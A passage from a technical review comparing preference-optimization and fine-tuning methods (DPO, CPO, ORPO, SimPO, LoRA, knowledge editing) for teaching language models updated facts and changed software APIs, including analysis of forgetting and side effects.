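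Even the corrected method made Qwen slightly worse at dated questions about new facts. For 72% of the questions it no longer answered correctly, Qwen gave the answer to a different case, and for only 5% it gave the old fact from the same case. In the Norvale example, the more common error would be naming another town's new mayor instead of Ivo Marchetti when asked who the current mayor is.

The high scores also don't reflect how repetitive some answers were. After style-debiased DPO, 18% of Llama's answers on AToKE ran to more than 1,000 words, mostly one or two sentences repeated. One answer stated 113 times that a player had belonged to the Hungarian national team. The grader was the same gpt-5-mini that had sorted the training pairs, and nobody checked its judgments by hand. It accepted an answer if it contained the right name and nothing that contradicted it, so repetition did not lower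 the score.

### What should carry over to CPO, ORPO and SimPO

Yamamoto and Kawahara left out ORPO and SimPO because neither has a reference model to keep training close to what the model has stored. They also did not test CPO, which lacks one too. The formulas for these three methods still suggest which findings should apply to them.

All three objectives push down the rejected answer, so a correct one should cause some harm in each. Suppose "Ivo Marchetti" has three tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model's own "The mayor of Norvale is Ivo Marchetti" has nine tokens with an average of −0.3. With the same settings as in the earlier worked example, the first pushes on the two total log-probabilities are:

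| Loss | Upward push on the chosen answer | Downward push on the correct rejected answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| CPO | 1.054 | 0.054 | 19 |
| ORPO | 0.372 | 0.039 | 10 |
| SimPO | 0.645 | 0.215 | 3 |

CPO and ORPO would mostly act as supervised training here, so they should damage correct answers less than DPO, as long as β and λ stay small. But a supervised term directly raises the probability of only the answers in the training data. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, CPO's supervised term did not prevent the seven-point drop on short questions about other subjects.

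SimPO's effect is harder to predict. Its length averaging weakens the push on every token of a long rejected answer, and SamPO's small advantage over DPO on QuALITY suggests this helps. But SimPO's push stays strong until the short answer leads by about 0.5 per token. In this example the short answer starts 1.2 behind, so training would have to change the model's preferred wording a lot to close a gap unrelated to who the mayor is.

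The weight p/(1−p) should not carry over unchanged to CPO, ORPO and SimPO. It works in DPO because the gradient for every pair starts with the same scaling factor, and swapping the two answers doesn't change it. In the other three objectives, the scaling depends on how probable the two answers already are. For the pair above, the logistic factor in SimPO's gradient is 0.97 in the normal direction but 0.20 after the answers swap roles, because the model's own wording is already more probable. The inverted pair would therefore need about five times the weight to compensate, and this multiplier would differ from pair to pair.

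A simpler option with CPO or ORPO is to drop the contrast from any pair whose rejected answer is correct and keep the supervised term. On QuALITY, removing such pairs from DPO left accuracy at its starting level, so dropping the contrast would probably prevent damage without improving accuracy much. Using documented old answers as the rejected samples avoids the problem from the start, because "Ada Brook" is never a correct answer to a question about the current mayor.

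For outdated facts, the most useful step is to add dated questions whose correct answer is the old one, which should help with any loss. The training set would include "Who was mayor of Norvale in 2024?" with "Ada Brook" as the chosen answer, alongside the dated and undated questions whose answer is "Ivo Marchetti". CPO and ORPO would then train the model on the old answer directly through their supervised terms, while SimPO would only train the model to prefer it to whatever answer the engineer had rejected for 2024.

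## A direct comparison on changed software interfaces

Software libraries change often, and their developers document both the old and new versions. A program uses a library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions the library offers and the parameters each function accepts. When a release adds or removes a parameter, a language model trained on older code may keep writing the old call. *CodeSync* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on the same set of such changes. It omits CPO, but no other study discussed here compares as many of the methods on changed facts.

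### The updates and the tests

Wang and colleagues compared older and newer releases of six Python libraries, including pandas, NumPy and PyTorch. They found about 6,000 changed APIs and kept the 220 for which they could collect 15 real uses from GitHub. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote each use twice, once for the old release and once for the new, and the researchers checked by hand that the two versions differed enough. Ten uses of each API went into the training set, which makes 2,200 pairs, and five went into the tests. There are three tasks, with 1,100 questions each:

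- completion, where the model fills in the arguments after the name of a function
- error correction, where the model rewrites an outdated call
- multiple choice, where the old call is one of three wrong options

The tests cover the same 220 APIs in unfamiliar code, so they measure generalization rather than portability.

One training pair concerns a PyTorch function that loads saved weights into a model. The chosen answer is `(state_dict, strict=True, assign=False)` and the rejected answer is `(state_dict, strict=True)`. Supervised training uses only the chosen answer. The rejected answer is still correct, because `assign` is optional and false by default, so the old call works in the new release and does the same thing. Old calls make better rejected answers when a release removes a parameter, because the old call then fails. Flask, for example, removed the `app` parameter from one of its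 functions.

### Average results

The five models have between 6.7 and 8 billion weights, and three of them specialize in code. For completion and error correction, the table uses BLEU, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. HumanEval is a set of 164 ordinary programming problems, and here the models get five attempts at each. Retention is the share of the original model's HumanEval score that remains after training. All figures are averages over the five models.

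| Training | Weights trained | Completion | Error correction | Multiple choice | HumanEval retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.8 | 21.9 | 26.5% | 100% |
| Supervised | All | 23.6 | 36.1 | 22.4% | 90.9% |
| Supervised | LoRA | 14.6 | 33.6 | 21.7% | 97.5% |
| DPO | LoRA | 25.1 | 42.4 | 26.7% | 97.6% |
| ORPO | LoRA | 24.1 | 40.4 | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| SimPO | LoRA | 25.7 | 41.0 | 27.9% | 95.7% |

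A preference method has the best average on all three tasks, and DPO also has the best retention of any training method. But the results for individual models are much less consistent, so the averages are not enough to conclude that engineers should train on preference pairs.

### Where the ranking reverses

The next table gives the best method for each model and task, with its score.

| Model | Completion | Error correction | Multiple choice |
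|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORPO, 24.9 | DPO, 46.2 | Full supervised, 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SimPO, 23.9 | ORPO, 56.9 | SimPO, 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimPO, 26.8 | Supervised LoRA, 43.8 | SimPO, 36.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Full supervised, 31.6 | Full supervised, 46.5 | SimPO, 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | ORPO, 28.4 | Full supervised, 55.6 | No training, 31.3% |

In completion, the preference methods average slightly higher than full supervised training only because of the two Qwen models. On the other three models, full supervised training averages 27.3, compared with 26.6 for SimPO, 25.8 for DPO and 24.8 for ORPO.

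In error correction, the preference methods lead only because of Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 55 to 57 with them and less than 20 with either kind of supervised training. Without this model, full supervised training comes first with 41.2, and DPO follows with 39.1. The Qwen2.5-Coder results may contain a mistake, because on a third measure, edit distance, the paper reports the same three values for the preference methods in error correction as in completion (46.12, 53.43 and 45.22), which looks like a copying error.

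The multiple-choice scores are close to the 25% that random guessing would produce. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 31% to between 6% and 8% with every method because it stopped following the instructions for answering. CodeLlama rose from 10.9% to 25.4% with SimPO, which is about chance, so it may have learned how to answer rather than which call is right. The gains on Llama (from 29.1% to 36.6%) and Qwen2.5-Coder (from 32.6% to 37.9%) are better evidence of learning, but both models still chose wrongly more than 60% of the time.

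Wang and colleagues also report the chance of at least one correct choice in three or five attempts. These figures are less useful because a model guessing at random would succeed within five attempts 76% of the time. Some are also impossible. After full supervised training, Qwen2.5-Coder scores 45.58% with three attempts and 45.03% with five, but extra attempts cannot lower the chance of success.

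### What BLEU rewards

BLEU is a poor test of whether a model has learned an update, because the old and new calls are so similar. In the PyTorch pair, the new call has 11 names, values and punctuation marks, and the old call has 7. With the new call as the reference, the standard formula gives the old call a BLEU score of 47, which is higher than any model's completion score after any kind of training.

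Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) show the same problem on real code in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*. They selected prompts for which a model always wrote a deprecated function, one that the library's developers are phasing out. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced the right function on 2.7% of these prompts, yet its BLEU score was 40.4.

If the untrained models in CodeSync had simply written the old calls, they would probably have scored far more than 6.8. They must have made other mistakes too, such as adding text around the arguments or choosing arguments the programmer did not use. Much of the improvement in completion may therefore come from learning to return a plain list of arguments in the expected style.

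Wang and colleagues also tested larger models without training them, and the results fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.3 in completion, below the average of every preference method, but 36.1% in multiple choice, well above all of them. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 19.3 in completion, but reached 51.8 in error correction, where the prompt contains an old call to copy from. Both models are now old, but their results make it doubtful that the small models' higher completion scores reflect better knowledge of the libraries.

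None of CodeSync's scores measures how often a trained model still wrote the old call, so the paper does not directly test the main reason for using a rejected answer.

### Unequal training runs

The preference methods all used LoRA, so the fairest comparison is with supervised LoRA. They score about ten points higher on completion on average, and every preference method beats supervised LoRA on every model. A gap that large and consistent is unlikely to be noise, but the loss was not the only difference between the runs.

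The learning rates listed for Qwen2.5-7B are 0.0001 for both LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning, and 0.000005 for the preference methods. LoRA and full fine-tuning usually need very different rates, so at least one of the supervised runs was probably badly tuned. A rate too low for LoRA would have made it a weak baseline for the preference methods, while a rate too high for full fine-tuning could explain some of the drop in HumanEval scores.

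The other difference is the amount of training: supervised training lasted 3 epochs and preference training 3.5. The appendix describes the preference runs as "based on LoRA SFT", which could mean that they used the same LoRA settings or that they started from the model already trained with supervised LoRA. In the second case, the preference models had 6.5 epochs of training in total, 3 of them supervised.

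The losses suggest that the preference runs started from the supervised model. The two PyTorch calls share their first six pieces, in the same context, so these pieces cancel in the DPO loss. They do not quite cancel in SimPO, which averages over each answer's length. If each piece were one token, a shared token would count for 1/11 of the chosen answer's score and 1/7 of the rejected answer's, so training would slightly lower its probability. Neither loss directly teaches a model to write the shared part of the call, yet training with either one raised the average completion score from 6.8 to more than 25. This is easier to explain if the models had already learned the shared part in an earlier supervised stage.

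A supervised LoRA run with 6.5 epochs and a well-chosen learning rate would show how much of the ten-point gap comes from the rejected answers. Prompt wording probably does not explain the gap, because any effect should have helped supervised training. The supervised prompt names the function and asks for its parameters, much as the completion test does, while the preference prompt only asks the model to complete the call.

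It is also not entirely clear which losses Wang and colleagues used. Unlike the original methods, their ORPO formula penalizes moving away from a reference model and has no supervised term, and their SimPO loss has no further effect once the answers are far enough apart. They trained with LLaMA-Factory, a standard software package, so they probably used ordinary ORPO and SimPO but described them inaccurately. They also set SimPO's β to 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues used values from 2 to 10. With such a small β, the push against the old call hardly weakens as the gap between the answers grows.

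On HumanEval, supervised LoRA retained as much performance as DPO and slightly more than ORPO and SimPO, so the advantage over full supervised training seems to come from LoRA rather than the preference losses. Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting was minimal, but they base this on five attempts per problem. With only one attempt, a stricter test, Llama's score fell from 51.8% to 37.3% after full supervised training, to 40.2% after DPO and to about 44% with the other methods.

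Other work on code also suggests that the value of preference training depends on the task. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports that supervised training was enough for one group of tasks, which included writing correct and secure code. Adding DPO on those tasks helped little or did harm. On a second group, supervised training followed by DPO worked best. Replacing an outdated call has a clear right answer, so it seems closer to the first group.

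CodeSync therefore shows that LoRA with preference pairs can reach roughly the same scores as full supervised training, with less damage to general programming ability. It does not show that the rejected answers cause this result. The differences among DPO, ORPO and SimPO are too small and inconsistent to show which is best.

### Training time and the number of examples

Supervised LoRA was the fastest method overall. Lin and colleagues, citing CodeSync, say the preference methods took two to three times as long. Among these, SimPO was the fastest and ORPO the slowest on all five models. ORPO took longer than DPO, which is odd because only DPO needs a reference model. ORPO's times varied the most, so batch sizes or the load on the machines may have affected them.

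To find out how many examples an update needs, Wang and colleagues took 32 APIs with more than 50 known uses each and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5, 10, 20 or 50 uses per API. With all four LoRA methods, completion scores were relatively poor with five examples and better with ten, but improved little beyond that, so they recommend ten. Because the number of epochs was the same, larger sets also meant more training, and the improvement from five to ten may not come entirely from the greater variety of examples. The model was probably also familiar already with APIs that have so many public uses, so a rarely used function might need more examples.

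Scores were similar for ordinary functions and initializers, which create objects, but clearly lower for methods, which belong to an object. To complete `x.reshape(`, a model must infer from the surrounding code what kind of object `x` is, because different libraries have methods with the same name. More examples of the new parameters would not necessarily help it do that.

### The missing evidence on CPO

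None of the studies discussed here compares CPO with full supervised training, LoRA, ORPO and SimPO on updated facts. The closest substitute is CoRSA, which keeps DPO's reference model.

Yuan and colleagues tested CPO alongside DPO and three related objectives, IPO, KTO and RSO, in their factuality experiments, which used about 2,700 pairs of biographies for each model. The table gives the score on new biographies and the average over four tests, three of which covered other kinds of question.

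| Training | Llama-2-7B: biographies | Llama-2-7B: average | Llama-3-8B: biographies | Llama-3-8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 58.4 | 86.4 | 78.2 |
| CPO | 89.2 | 63.4 | 91.3 | 72.5 |
| DPO | 87.4 | 62.8 | 91.9 | 72.6 |
| IPO | 85.7 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 73.2 |
| KTO | 82.9 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 73.8 |
| RSO | 87.6 | 62.7 | 89.8 | 69.7 |

CPO did slightly better than the other methods on Llama-2, where it also left the fewest wrong claims per biography (3.5, compared with 4.3 for DPO and 6.0 before training). On Llama-3 it did about as well as DPO. The test used only 44 biographies and one learning rate for every method, so these small differences do not establish a ranking.

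The experiment shows that CPO can make a model more accurate about things it has already partly learned. None of the facts had changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether CPO can teach something new. It also lacks a supervised baseline, which matters more for CPO than for the other objectives because CPO includes a full supervised term.

CPO's formula gives some idea of how it would behave on CodeSync. With β = 0.1, most of the training signal comes from the supervised term, so CPO would probably behave much like further supervised training. It would train the whole new call, including the part shared with the old one, and add a small extra signal on the arguments that differ. Both research groups used LLaMA-Factory, so adding CPO to the CodeSync comparison should not take much work.

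### Correcting deprecated functions one at a time

Lin and colleagues measured directly whether a trained model writes the right function. For 145 deprecated functions with known replacements, they collected real code in which programmers had used the replacement. For each of three small coding models, they kept only the prompts on which the model wrote the deprecated function in all three attempts. This filter is stricter than the one-in-five filter in the unlearning experiments on outdated functions.

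They then compared ten editing methods, which train on one example at a time. The best was AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that gives a higher rank to the matrices that matter most. It taught the new functions well but often changed the model's output on unrelated code. Lin and colleagues therefore designed a variant, AdaLoRA-L, that chooses which layers to train:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the name of the new function.
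2. Score each layer by the average squared gradient of its trainable weights.
3. Freeze the layers that score highly for all functions, because they probably hold general knowledge.
4. Train only the remaining layers that score highly for the function in question.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote the right function. The last column shows how often it still wrote the same function as before on unrelated code. ReplaceAPI is a program that searches the model's output for deprecated functions, substitutes the new name and lets the model continue from there. It does not change the model's weights.

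| Method | Trained prompt | Rewritten prompt | Different code, same function | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| LoRA | 24.0% | 17.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

AdaLoRA-L greatly reduced the damage to unrelated code. Its HumanEval score also fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% after editing, while AdaLoRA's fell to 36.6%.

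The result for ordinary LoRA should not count against the method. The model kept only 5.5% of its answers to unrelated questions, which means it had broken down, probably because the learning rate of 0.005 was 50 times the rate Wang and colleagues used for supervised LoRA. The adapters also covered only the attention matrices.

On different code that needed the same function, AdaLoRA-L wrote the correct function name 74.3% of the time but matched the programmer's whole line only 21.4% of the time. Some of the other lines may still have been valid, since a call can often take different arguments. On the trained prompts, AdaLoRA-L matched the whole line far more often than ReplaceAPI did (63.9% against 22.8%), because ReplaceAPI corrects only the name and the model fills in the arguments from its earlier training. ReplaceAPI is also slower, at 3.3 seconds per completion instead of 1.6. But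 it works with any model and scores almost perfectly on unrelated code, so it is a sensible choice when only the name has changed.

Lin and colleagues left out preference methods because of longer training times and the extra work of designing rewards. The second reason is mistaken, since DPO, ORPO and SimPO need no separate reward. Without these methods, the study cannot show whether using the deprecated function as a rejected answer would have worked better than AdaLoRA-L.

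### Training a model to use update notes

The alternative to storing each change in the weights is to put the library's documentation in the prompt. Ashik, Wang and colleagues tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) with 270 real API changes and eleven models. When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, the models used the updated API in about 75% of their programs, and 42.6% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%, and asking the models to reason or to check their own code raised it by a further 11 points. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are well behind today's best, so current models may do considerably better.

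In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to make better use of such notes. Each of their roughly 2,000 training examples contains a description of a real API change and a piece of old code, which the model must rewrite for the new release. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and a modified version of it called DAPO. The model writes out its reasoning, then the code, and gets a higher reward the more closely the code resembles a correct rewrite. Code with a syntax error gets the lowest reward.

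The comparison uses CodeUpdateArena, whose interface updates are invented, so no model could have learned them earlier. The model receives a note about the update and must write a program that passes a set of tests. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | DeepSeek-Coder-7B: updates | DeepSeek-Coder-7B: HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: updates | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: HumanEval+ |
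|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Supervised | 53.4 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| ReCode with GRPO | 63.6 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| ReCode with DAPO | 63.6 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 81.7 |

(The paper gives Qwen's loss on HumanEval+ after supervised training as 11.7 points, but its scores differ by 13.9.)

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on both models and did less damage to their general programming ability. However, the models were trained to rewrite old code but tested on writing new programs. This favors a method that teaches a general habit of reading the note over one that teaches the model to imitate particular rewrites.

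Qwen improved by 7.4 points when Wu and colleagues rewarded partial similarity to the correct rewrite, but by 1.1 points when they gave full reward only for an exact match. If no sampled answer matches exactly, the answers can all get the same reward, and GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. The same problem arose with the secret codes in the experiment by Tan and colleagues.

ReCode therefore solves a different problem from CodeSync. The trained model still needs the note in every prompt, just as a model trained this way would still need the news report to name Norvale's new mayor. But one round of training can help with later updates that were not in the training data, whereas every method in CodeSync needs new examples for each changed function.

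## Side effects on general abilities and earlier knowledge

Tests of a new fact usually cover only that fact, but a model that learns to name Ivo Marchetti as mayor of Norvale may also get worse at arithmetic or start naming Marchetti as the mayor of other towns. In published experiments, the damage ranges from almost nothing to total collapse and depends at least as much on the learning rate and training data as on the loss function.

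### Why training on one fact changes others

Different facts share the same weights. Suppose a matrix W receives the vector x when the model processes the question about Norvale's mayor, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A training step with learning rate η changes W to W − ηδxᵀ. For another question, with input x′, the output becomes

$$W'x' = Wx' - \eta\,(x \cdot x')\,\delta$$

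The step moves the other output in the same direction, in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs. Suppose all inputs have length 1, and x has an inner product of 0.8 with the input about the mayor of Eastmere, a neighbouring town, and 0.1 with the input about the painter of *The Night Watch*. The step moves the Eastmere answer towards "Ivo" 80% as far as it moves the Norvale answer, and the answer about the painter 10% as far.

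In pretraining, documents about Eastmere would push its answer back, but a training set about Norvale alone has no such documents. Narrow data also reinforces whatever its examples have in common. If every example is a question followed by just a name, every step pushes the model towards short, confident answers, and these pushes add up even though the names differ.

Another cause is that CPO, ORPO and SimPO contain no term for how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one question is

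$$\text{KL} = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer and p is the trained model's. Suppose the starting model gives "Ada Brook" a probability of 0.72 and "Ivo Marchetti" 0.0054. If training changes these to 0.05 and 0.90, the divergence is 2.4. If training continues until they are 0.0005 and 0.95, it is 5.7. The extra training raises the probability of "Ivo Marchetti" only slightly but more than doubles the divergence. A contrastive loss term whose gradient shrinks slowly, such as CPO's with β = 0.1, can have this effect.

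In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that drift on the newly trained task predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. In the classifier, the size of the weight changes explained only 34–58%, so small weight changes do not guarantee that a model forgets little. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting, so drift explained about 27% of the variation there. Drift is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but engineers still have to test the model.

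### What the model has lost

Several different changes can cause the same wrong answer on a test:

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A skill | The model makes mistakes in long division | Compare benchmark scores before and after training |
| An unrelated fact | It names the wrong painter of *The Night Watch* | Repeat questions it used to answer correctly |
| An earlier update | It no longer names the harbour master it learned last month | Retest all earlier updates |
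| The answer format | It writes a name where the test expects an option letter | Put worked examples in the prompt |

Few studies check all four. In the experiments described earlier, CodeSync's HumanEval scores, the thirteen benchmarks in the web-page update and the clinical conversations used alongside SEER-Bench mostly measure skills. AToKE tests recall of the replaced facts.

### The learning rate

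After Meng and colleagues released Llama 3 models trained with SimPO, users reported that the models had become worse on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and on MMLU. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
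| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 raised the chat score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by 20 and the general knowledge score by 7. By contrast, Gemma-2-9B-it's chat score rose from 51.1% to 71.0% at the same highest rate, while GSM8K stayed at 87.4% and MMLU fell only from 72.7% to 71.5%. A rate that is safe for one model may therefore damage another. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but did not identify it.

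Some of Llama's drop on MMLU was probably due to a change of format. The tests in the table gave the model no worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, the trained model scored 66.5% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% before training. The mathematics score fell from 68.7% to 55.7% even with examples, so that drop is harder to explain by format.

Meng and colleagues credit SimPO's usually small drift to low learning rates, varied preference data and the robustness of large models. A list of corrected facts is not varied and may need a higher learning rate, so their results with chat data may not carry over. CodeSync used SimPO with LoRA at a rate of 0.000005. LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so this was comparable to the 0.0000005 at which Llama kept its skills, which may help explain why the models retained so much of their HumanEval performance.

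The loss also matters. The next table gives GSM8K scores for four starting models, with five examples in the prompt. Two of the four are base models that first went through supervised training on chat data.

| Training | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
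| CPO | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% |
| ORPO | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

CPO never lost more than two points, and ORPO lost at most about four. DPO lost up to 19 and SimPO up to 18. The paper attributes ORPO's good results to its supervised term, and CPO's supervised term should help in the same way. CPO preserved its scores better than ORPO on both Instruct models, which is consistent with supervised training making up a larger share of CPO's initial update.

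Two features of the experiment limit how far this applies to facts. Meng and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, so the rates may explain some of the difference. For the Instruct models, the chosen responses were sampled from the model itself, so the supervised term reinforced text that the model was already likely to write, which would not be true of a new mayor's name.

### From one new fact to 3,000

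Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, directly measured how teaching a model new facts affects its answers about other facts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 questions drawn from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, using ten prompts for each. The model answered 2,732 questions correctly on every prompt, 3,931 on some and 14,373 on none. They then taught it between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts with supervised training and asked all the questions again.

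The adapter had rank 1, covered only the MLP matrices, and was trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. It still learned 98% of 3,000 facts, far more than the rank-64 adapter in *User as Engram*, so a low rank is not always what limits memorization. However, the test was lenient because it used the trained wording and accepted any response that contained the answer.

The table shows the side effects. "Gained" counts questions whose answers went from never right to always right, including those in the training set, and "lost" counts the reverse. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The benchmark scores come from the appendix of the paper by Pletenev and colleagues.

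| Facts taught | Gained | Lost | Refusals | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15% | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 111 | 409 | 0% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 241 | 392 | 0% | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 185 | 314 | 0% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500, plus 500 known facts | 748 | 802 | 0% | 65.5% | 29.7% |

Training on ten facts did more damage than training on a hundred on several measures. All ten fit into one batch of 16, so ten epochs probably meant only about ten training steps, each pushing the model towards the same few answers. The number of different answers in the test fell by half, and the model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 responses. Correcting only a few facts can therefore still damage a model.

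Refusals disappeared almost immediately. The untrained model often replied that it could not find or verify the information, but every training example gave an answer. The loss of refusals also explains some of the apparent learning. In the runs with at least ten new facts, the untrained model had declined to answer 10–21% of the questions that it came to answer correctly every time. On these questions, training may have made the model produce facts it had already stored, or guess correctly.

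After training on 500 new facts, the model replaced 23% of the lost answers with answers from the training set. About 80% of the losses involved a type of subject or answer that also occurred in the training data. This fits the shared-weight explanation, in which training on a fact about one mayor most disturbs what the model knows about other mayors. But 500 random facts cover many types, so a large overlap would also occur by chance.

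Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in facts the model already knows because this gave the best balance of gains and losses in many runs, although the evidence is mixed. With 3,000 new facts, adding one known fact per new fact lowered the rate at which other facts moved to a worse category from 0.235 to 0.202, and adding ten lowered it to 0.149. But with ten, the model learned only 48% of the new facts, so some of the protection came from learning less. With 500 new facts, increasing the number of known facts per new fact from one to ten raised the number of lost facts from 802 to 1,134.

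Adding known facts to the training data did not preserve general skills either. With 500 new facts, MMLU fell to 64.9% when the model trained on them alone and to 55.4% when ten known facts were added for each new one. The known facts were also short questions with short answers, so they lengthened training without adding variety. Earlier experiments found that paraphrases help a model learn new facts. Here, ten paraphrases of each new fact kept learning close to 100%, but they raised the rate at which the model lost old facts from 0.195 to 0.250 at 500 new facts.

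The learning rate was high even for LoRA, and a lower one might have done less harm. The experiment used only supervised training, so it cannot show whether including a rejected answer would have reduced or increased the losses.

### Forgetting an earlier stage of training

Developers often train a model in stages, such as supervised training on facts followed by preference training on chat. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that the second stage undoes part of the first because each stage minimizes only its own loss.

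Later training can undo earlier training, as in a model with one weight, w. Suppose the first loss is (w − 1)² and the second is (w + 1)². Training on the first loss moves w to 1, and training on the second then moves it to −1, where the two losses add up to 4. At w = 0 they would add up to only 2. Making either stage longer does not help, because the second stage always ends near −1.

DPO's reference model doesn't solve this problem. It limits changes in the answers to the preference prompts, but the first stage may have taught answers to quite different questions. If the preference data never mentions Norvale, the model can stop answering "Ivo Marchetti" without raising the DPO loss.

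Fernando and colleagues study the opposite order, DPO followed by supervised training. They prove that for some datasets, the gap between this procedure and the best compromise between the two training objectives never closes, however long each stage lasts. The proof assumes that the model is a softmax over fixed features, which amounts to training only the output layer. This order matters for knowledge updates because engineers usually start with a chat model that has already been through preference training, and supervised training on new facts can then weaken its chat behaviour.

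The proposed remedy is to train on both losses together. Adding the losses at every step takes much more memory, so ALRIGHT instead chooses one of them at random at each step. With a setting of 0.3, about 30% of the steps would use DPO and 70% supervised training. A variant called MAXRIGHT adapts the choice during training. On Llama 3 8B, the joint methods improved on sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU and by up to 31% in the win rate for preferred responses, with little extra computation.

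CPO and ORPO combine a supervised term and a contrastive term in every step, so there is no later stage that could undo an earlier one. SimPO has no supervised term, so running it after supervised training on facts can undo some of that training.

This protection is narrower than in ALRIGHT, because Fernando and colleagues combine two different datasets, while CPO and ORPO apply both terms to the same pair. Their supervised term reinforces "Ivo Marchetti" as the mayor of Norvale, but it doesn't protect the fact about last month's harbour master or the model's chat behaviour unless the training set also contains examples of them. An engineer could alternate between CPO steps on corrected facts and steps on general data.

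### General preference pairs as an anchor

Jung and colleagues built a method around that kind of mixture. GLIME edits facts one at a time in the MLP matrices of five layers and combines three losses at each step:

$$L = L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The first is ordinary supervised loss on the new answer. The second has the form of CPO's contrast with β = 1, applied to a general chat prompt with a better and a worse response. The third is the supervised loss again, on three earlier edits that the method replays to keep the model from losing them.

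These pairs come from a public chat dataset and have nothing to do with the edited fact, so the old answer never serves as the rejected one. They act as an anchor, discouraging edits that spoil the model's preferences elsewhere. (Jung and colleagues abbreviate this part "CPO", for continual preference optimization, which is not the contrastive method compared here.)

GLIME also changes the gradient so that a new edit interferes less with earlier ones:

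$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - BB^\top)$$

Here G is the gradient for one matrix, and the columns of B are up to 256 input directions that earlier edits used. The formula removes those directions from the update. Suppose the model has already learned Norvale's mayor, with input (1, 0), and now has to learn Eastmere's, with input (0.8, 0.6). Projection leaves only (0, 0.6). The update no longer affects the Norvale output, because the inner product of (0, 0.6) and (1, 0) is zero. But its effect on the Eastmere output also shrinks, to 0.36 of the original, so learning the new fact takes longer.

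Jung and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the MQuAKE dataset, and tested the model only after the last edit. The plain fine-tuning method was FT-L, which trains a few layers on each new fact in turn. All answers came from free generation.

| Method | Trained prompts | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Multiple choice | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 3.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
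| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 20.9% | 43.4% | 7.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 63.3% | 18.4% |

FT-L destroyed the model when it applied corrections one by one, but most engineers would not fine-tune this way. Training on 1,000 facts together, in mixed batches, would avoid much of the overwriting. The result is a reason to avoid applying each correction separately as it arrives.

GLIME's weak point is locality. The next table shows scores on unrelated questions for two models and two datasets. It also includes GRACE, an editing method that stores edits separately and uses them only for similar questions.

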